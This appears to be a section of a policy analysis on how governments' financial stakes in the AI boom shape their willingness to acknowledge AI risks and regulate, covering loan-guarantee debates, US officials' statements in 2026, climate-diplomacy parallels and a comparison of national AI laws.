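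California's budget is more exposed to technology share prices than the federal government's because the state relies heavily on income tax from rich residents, many of whom receive part of their pay in technology shares. In November 2025 its Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises state lawmakers on the budget, attributed strong tax receipts to enthusiasm about AI and warned that the gains might not last.

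Some governments own part of the industry. In August 2025 the United States took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded but not yet paid. Taiwan's government owns about 6 per cent of TSMC. South Korea's public pension fund is a large shareholder in the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

A slowdown would probably hurt South Korea sooner than the United States. Chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, or about $173 billion of $710 billion, and the country does not have many cloud companies that could save money by ordering fewer chips. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks equipment suppliers such as Taiwan and South Korea are more likely than the United States to suffer the effects.

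The United Arab Emirates has put oil money into several competing AI developers through Abu Dhabi's fund MGX, which has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as well as Stargate. The fund's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, so one person both oversees the investments and helps to decide policy on the risks. That overlap is rarer in democracies, where investors usually influence policy through lobbying and elections. However, the Emirates need American permission to import the most advanced chips, which limits how far they could resist a US decision to slow AI development.

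### The dispute over a federal guarantee

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave investors reason to think that Washington might share the risk of financing AI infrastructure. She told a Wall Street Journal conference that banks, private investors and perhaps governments could help pay for it. Asked whether she meant a federal subsidy, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Such a guarantee would lower interest rates on the loans and let companies borrow a larger share of the cost.

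Later that day Friar wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop" for its infrastructure commitments. She said the word "backstop" had obscured her point that government and private companies both had to play their part in building industrial capacity. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", and added that he didn't think anyone had really been asking for one. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories.

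In a letter to the White House on 27 October, OpenAI had asked for a different kind of help, the extension of a tax credit for chip factories to data centres, AI servers and parts for the electricity grid. A tax credit makes building cheaper whether or not the project later succeeds, whereas a guarantee changes how much the borrower and lender have to fear from bad news, because it pays out only when something goes wrong.

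Sacks reasoned that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. This is a good reason not to rescue OpenAI alone. It does not apply to a slump that hits all five at once, along with their landlords and lenders, when a government would be under the most pressure to step in. An investor could believe what Sacks wrote and still expect help in a general crash.

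#### How an expected rescue changes the cost of candour

Take a developer and its lenders who have discovered a serious fault in a model. Announcing it will certainly cost them A. Keeping quiet carries a probability p of a disaster that would cost them L, and they expect the government to cover a share g of that loss. Silence is cheaper for them if:

A > p × (1 − g) × L

Suppose announcing a fault would cost a company $4 billion, while hiding it carries a 20 per cent chance of a $30 billion loss. With no rescue, hiding the fault has an expected cost of $6 billion, so the company does better to announce it. If the company expects the government to cover half the loss, that expected cost falls to $3 billion and the company does better to hide the fault. In this example, hiding the fault is the better choice for the company whenever it expects the government to cover more than a third of the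 loss.

The imbalance arises because governments tend to rescue companies in a crisis but seldom pay a company that withdraws a product before one. A federal loan guarantee would also give banks much less reason to ask how safe a borrower's models are, because less of their own money would be at risk. The government would then have a financial stake too. If it had guaranteed $100 billion of loans to data centres, the treasury would have to cover part of the losses from a safety law that left those data centres empty.

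A government guarantee for AI need not discourage developers from admitting danger. Governments that insure bank deposits also inspect the banks, and a guarantee for AI could require developers to disclose test results or lose their cover. If the guarantee paid for an orderly withdrawal as well as for a collapse, it might even make admissions more likely, though it would face the same difficulties as paying fossil fuel owners to stop.

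#### Officials' private warnings about the boom

Some officials expressed more worry in private than their superiors did in public. Raw Story's *Trump continues pushing for AI despite report warning of its dire risks* (2026) says that in July 2026 the news outlet NOTUS obtained an internal report in which Treasury analysts saw "significant risk" to the economic system from AI companies. On 21 October, during a worldwide fall in technology shares, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry (2026), *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, describes a similar split in the White House in September, with a private debate about whether AI could destabilise the economy at a time when Trump was calling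 safety concerns a hoax.

Bessent may have disagreed with his analysts, or he may have thought that talking about systemic risk would make the sell-off worse. Almost any finance minister would be guarded during a sell-off. Both leaks also come second-hand through a website hostile to Trump. The leaks support the idea that financial exposure makes officials less frank in public, but mainly about financial danger, which is different from admitting that a model is unsafe.

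### What the White House said about slowing down

Trump first replied to Amodei on Sunday 13 September, at a golf tournament in Ireland. He accepted that AI needed some regulation, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On Monday he posted that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" (Altoona Mirror, *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’*, 2026). He also said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about (Reuters, *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026).

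Trump also had economic reasons. Two weeks before Amodei's essay, he promised that communities with data centres would enjoy "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place" and warned them not to kill "the Golden Goose" (AFP's *Trump attacks AI data centre critics* (2026)). After the essay, he asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026)). On 29 September he said he would never stifle a technology that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and praised AI executives for the growth it would bring.

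Bessent relied more on the rivalry with China. A few days before the essay, he said that if China won the AI race, "there is no day after tomorrow" (ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). After the essay, he said that developers should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

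Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council, did not dispute that the models might be dangerous. He told developers that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that they wanted rules to hold back newer rivals and that they worried about lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. His argument has some force, since OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused part of their training a few weeks earlier. But it doesn't address developers that would slow down only if their rivals did too.

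#### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of several companies, including Amodei, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. The accord said it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing tremendous self-policing.

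Some of the companies were already doing part of what the accord sets out. None of its main steps requires anyone to delay a model, and the firms it covers helped to shape it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

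The president called the danger a hoax on 14 September but endorsed outside audits fifteen days later. Polls, hacks, the approaching midterm elections or the executives may have influenced him. Despite the money at stake, he accepted that someone should check the companies' work, as long as the checks were voluntary.

### Growth or China?

The Chinese news agency Cailian Press reported that the investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against US mortgages before 2008, is sure Trump's team knows AI is all that is holding up the economy and can't let it weaken. But Burry was guessing at other people's reasons, and he had bet against AI companies himself. According to the same report, Trump conceded that moving too fast might increase the risks, then asked why the United States should give up its lead in industries worth trillions.

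Officials mentioned China more often than growth in their replies to Amodei, but that doesn't show which concern mattered more to them. National security is the more respectable reason to give, and a president who privately feared a stock market crash would be unlikely to say so. Decisions in which national security and growth favor different choices are better evidence of officials' motives.

In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. He would have had a strong reason to refuse if keeping China behind had been his overriding priority. The decision is evidence of an economic motive but not proof, because supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

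A slowdown that included China would be another test. If both countries stopped where they were, and each could verify that the other had, the United States would keep its lead but lose much of the investment boom. Someone worried only about China should find that deal attractive. During President Xi's visit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump showed little interest in doing more. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said. He may have doubted that anyone could verify such a deal, or he may not have believed in the danger.

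That last explanation doesn't depend on money or China. Trump compared the people calling for guardrails with those who had warned about climate change, which he has also called a hoax. He was dismissing climate change that way long before AI mattered to the economy. He also revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, when the investment boom was much smaller. Growing financial dependence may have hardened his opposition to regulation, but can't have created it. Nobody can say with confidence from this record whether growth or China mattered more to him.

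### Oil states in climate negotiations

Climate diplomacy has a longer record and more countries to compare. Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum (2020) studied why some countries made more ambitious pledges than others under the Paris Agreement. Democracies and countries vulnerable to climate change tended to pledge more. Countries with large economies or large coal rents (the value of their coal minus the cost of producing it) tended to pledge less. This is the pattern to expect if financial exposure makes governments less willing to act, but a pledge doesn't measure willingness to admit a danger.

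At the UN climate conference in Poland in December 2018, most governments wanted to "welcome" an IPCC report on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States would agree only to "note" it. Oil provides about three-fifths of the Saudi government's revenue, and Kuwait depends on it even more heavily. Their refusal to welcome the report is a direct example of governments resisting bad news about an industry they depend on.

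But the United States was in the same group, even though its federal government gets only a small part of its revenue from oil. Three years earlier, under a different president, the country had helped negotiate the Paris Agreement while its oil industry was booming. Norway, which is rich in oil, was not in the group. A government's position evidently depends on who governs as well as on what the government would lose.

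The Emirates fit neither pattern neatly. Sultan Al Jaber, who runs Abu Dhabi's state oil company, presided over the 2023 climate conference in Dubai. Shortly before it, he said that no science showed a phase-out of fossil fuels was what would limit warming to 1.5 °C. The conference then became the first to call on countries to move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems. The text set no binding date for any country, so the concession was general and required little sacrifice.

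The US government's fiscal dependence on AI is modest compared with Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil, because most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's incomes and wages. AI could sway an American president more through its political effects, on jobs, share prices and the growth rate in an election year. Voters can also push the other way on all of these, which a Saudi minister has less reason to worry about.

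### Exposed governments that acted anyway

If financial exposure decided policy, the places with the most AI money would have the weakest rules. The record is more mixed than that:

| Government | What it stands to lose | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| California | Income tax from technology shares; the home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024, passed a disclosure law in 2025 |
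| South Korea | About a quarter of its exports | Brought a general AI law into force in January 2026 |
| United States | Growth, share prices, its Intel stake | Banned two Anthropic models for about two weeks in June 2026 |
| European Union | Much less, with no developer on the scale of the American leaders | Passed the AI Act in 2024, proposed delaying parts of it in November 2025 |
| Britain | Less, though it is courting data centres | Promised a law on the most powerful models in 2024, but had no bill by the end of 2025 |

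California fits the claim least well, because it depends heavily on AI companies and still regulated them. Its 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistle-blowers. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million, a trivial sum for a company worth a trillion dollars. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model and made it easier to sue them. In his veto message, he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state chose to require openness rather than impose limits that might have cost the industry a lot of money.

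South Korea's law is also lenient. It requires companies to manage the risks of very large models and to label AI-generated content, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and companies have a grace period of at least a year. The European Union had less to lose and passed much tougher rules, as the claim predicts. But it later wanted to delay some of them, and Britain has yet to produce its bill. Both cases show that a government may also hold back to protect an AI industry it does not yet have.

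The sharpest restriction was the June ban on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Trump administration feared that people could get round the models' safeguards against hacking. It had no AI safety law to rely on, so it used export controls, Garekar reports. A government that depended on AI investment therefore treated particular models as dangerous and acted at once, at some cost to an American company. But Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and the ban put little of the country's AI income at risk because rivals could serve Anthropic's customers in the meantime.

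Most state and local limits on data centres have nothing to do with dangerous models. In a Fox News poll in July, 70 per cent of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their area, amid complaints largely about electricity bills and noise. State lawmakers were introducing restrictions at a record pace. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, ordered developers who want state permits to make legally binding commitments on energy costs and the environment. These governments were giving up investment and future tax revenue, which shows that pressure from well-organised voters can outweigh the money, but not that the governments were any more willing to accept evidence about AI safety.

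On 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" for AI and called the issue a top priority. Two days later he said that AI companies could regulate themselves. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for decisive action to slow AI development. Neither man offered a concrete plan. Both were responding to the same hacks and stock market, and both had an election in seven weeks.

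In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, neither of which can bind anyone. The following month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI. The channel the United States agreed with China a year later is narrower and deals with incidents after they have begun.
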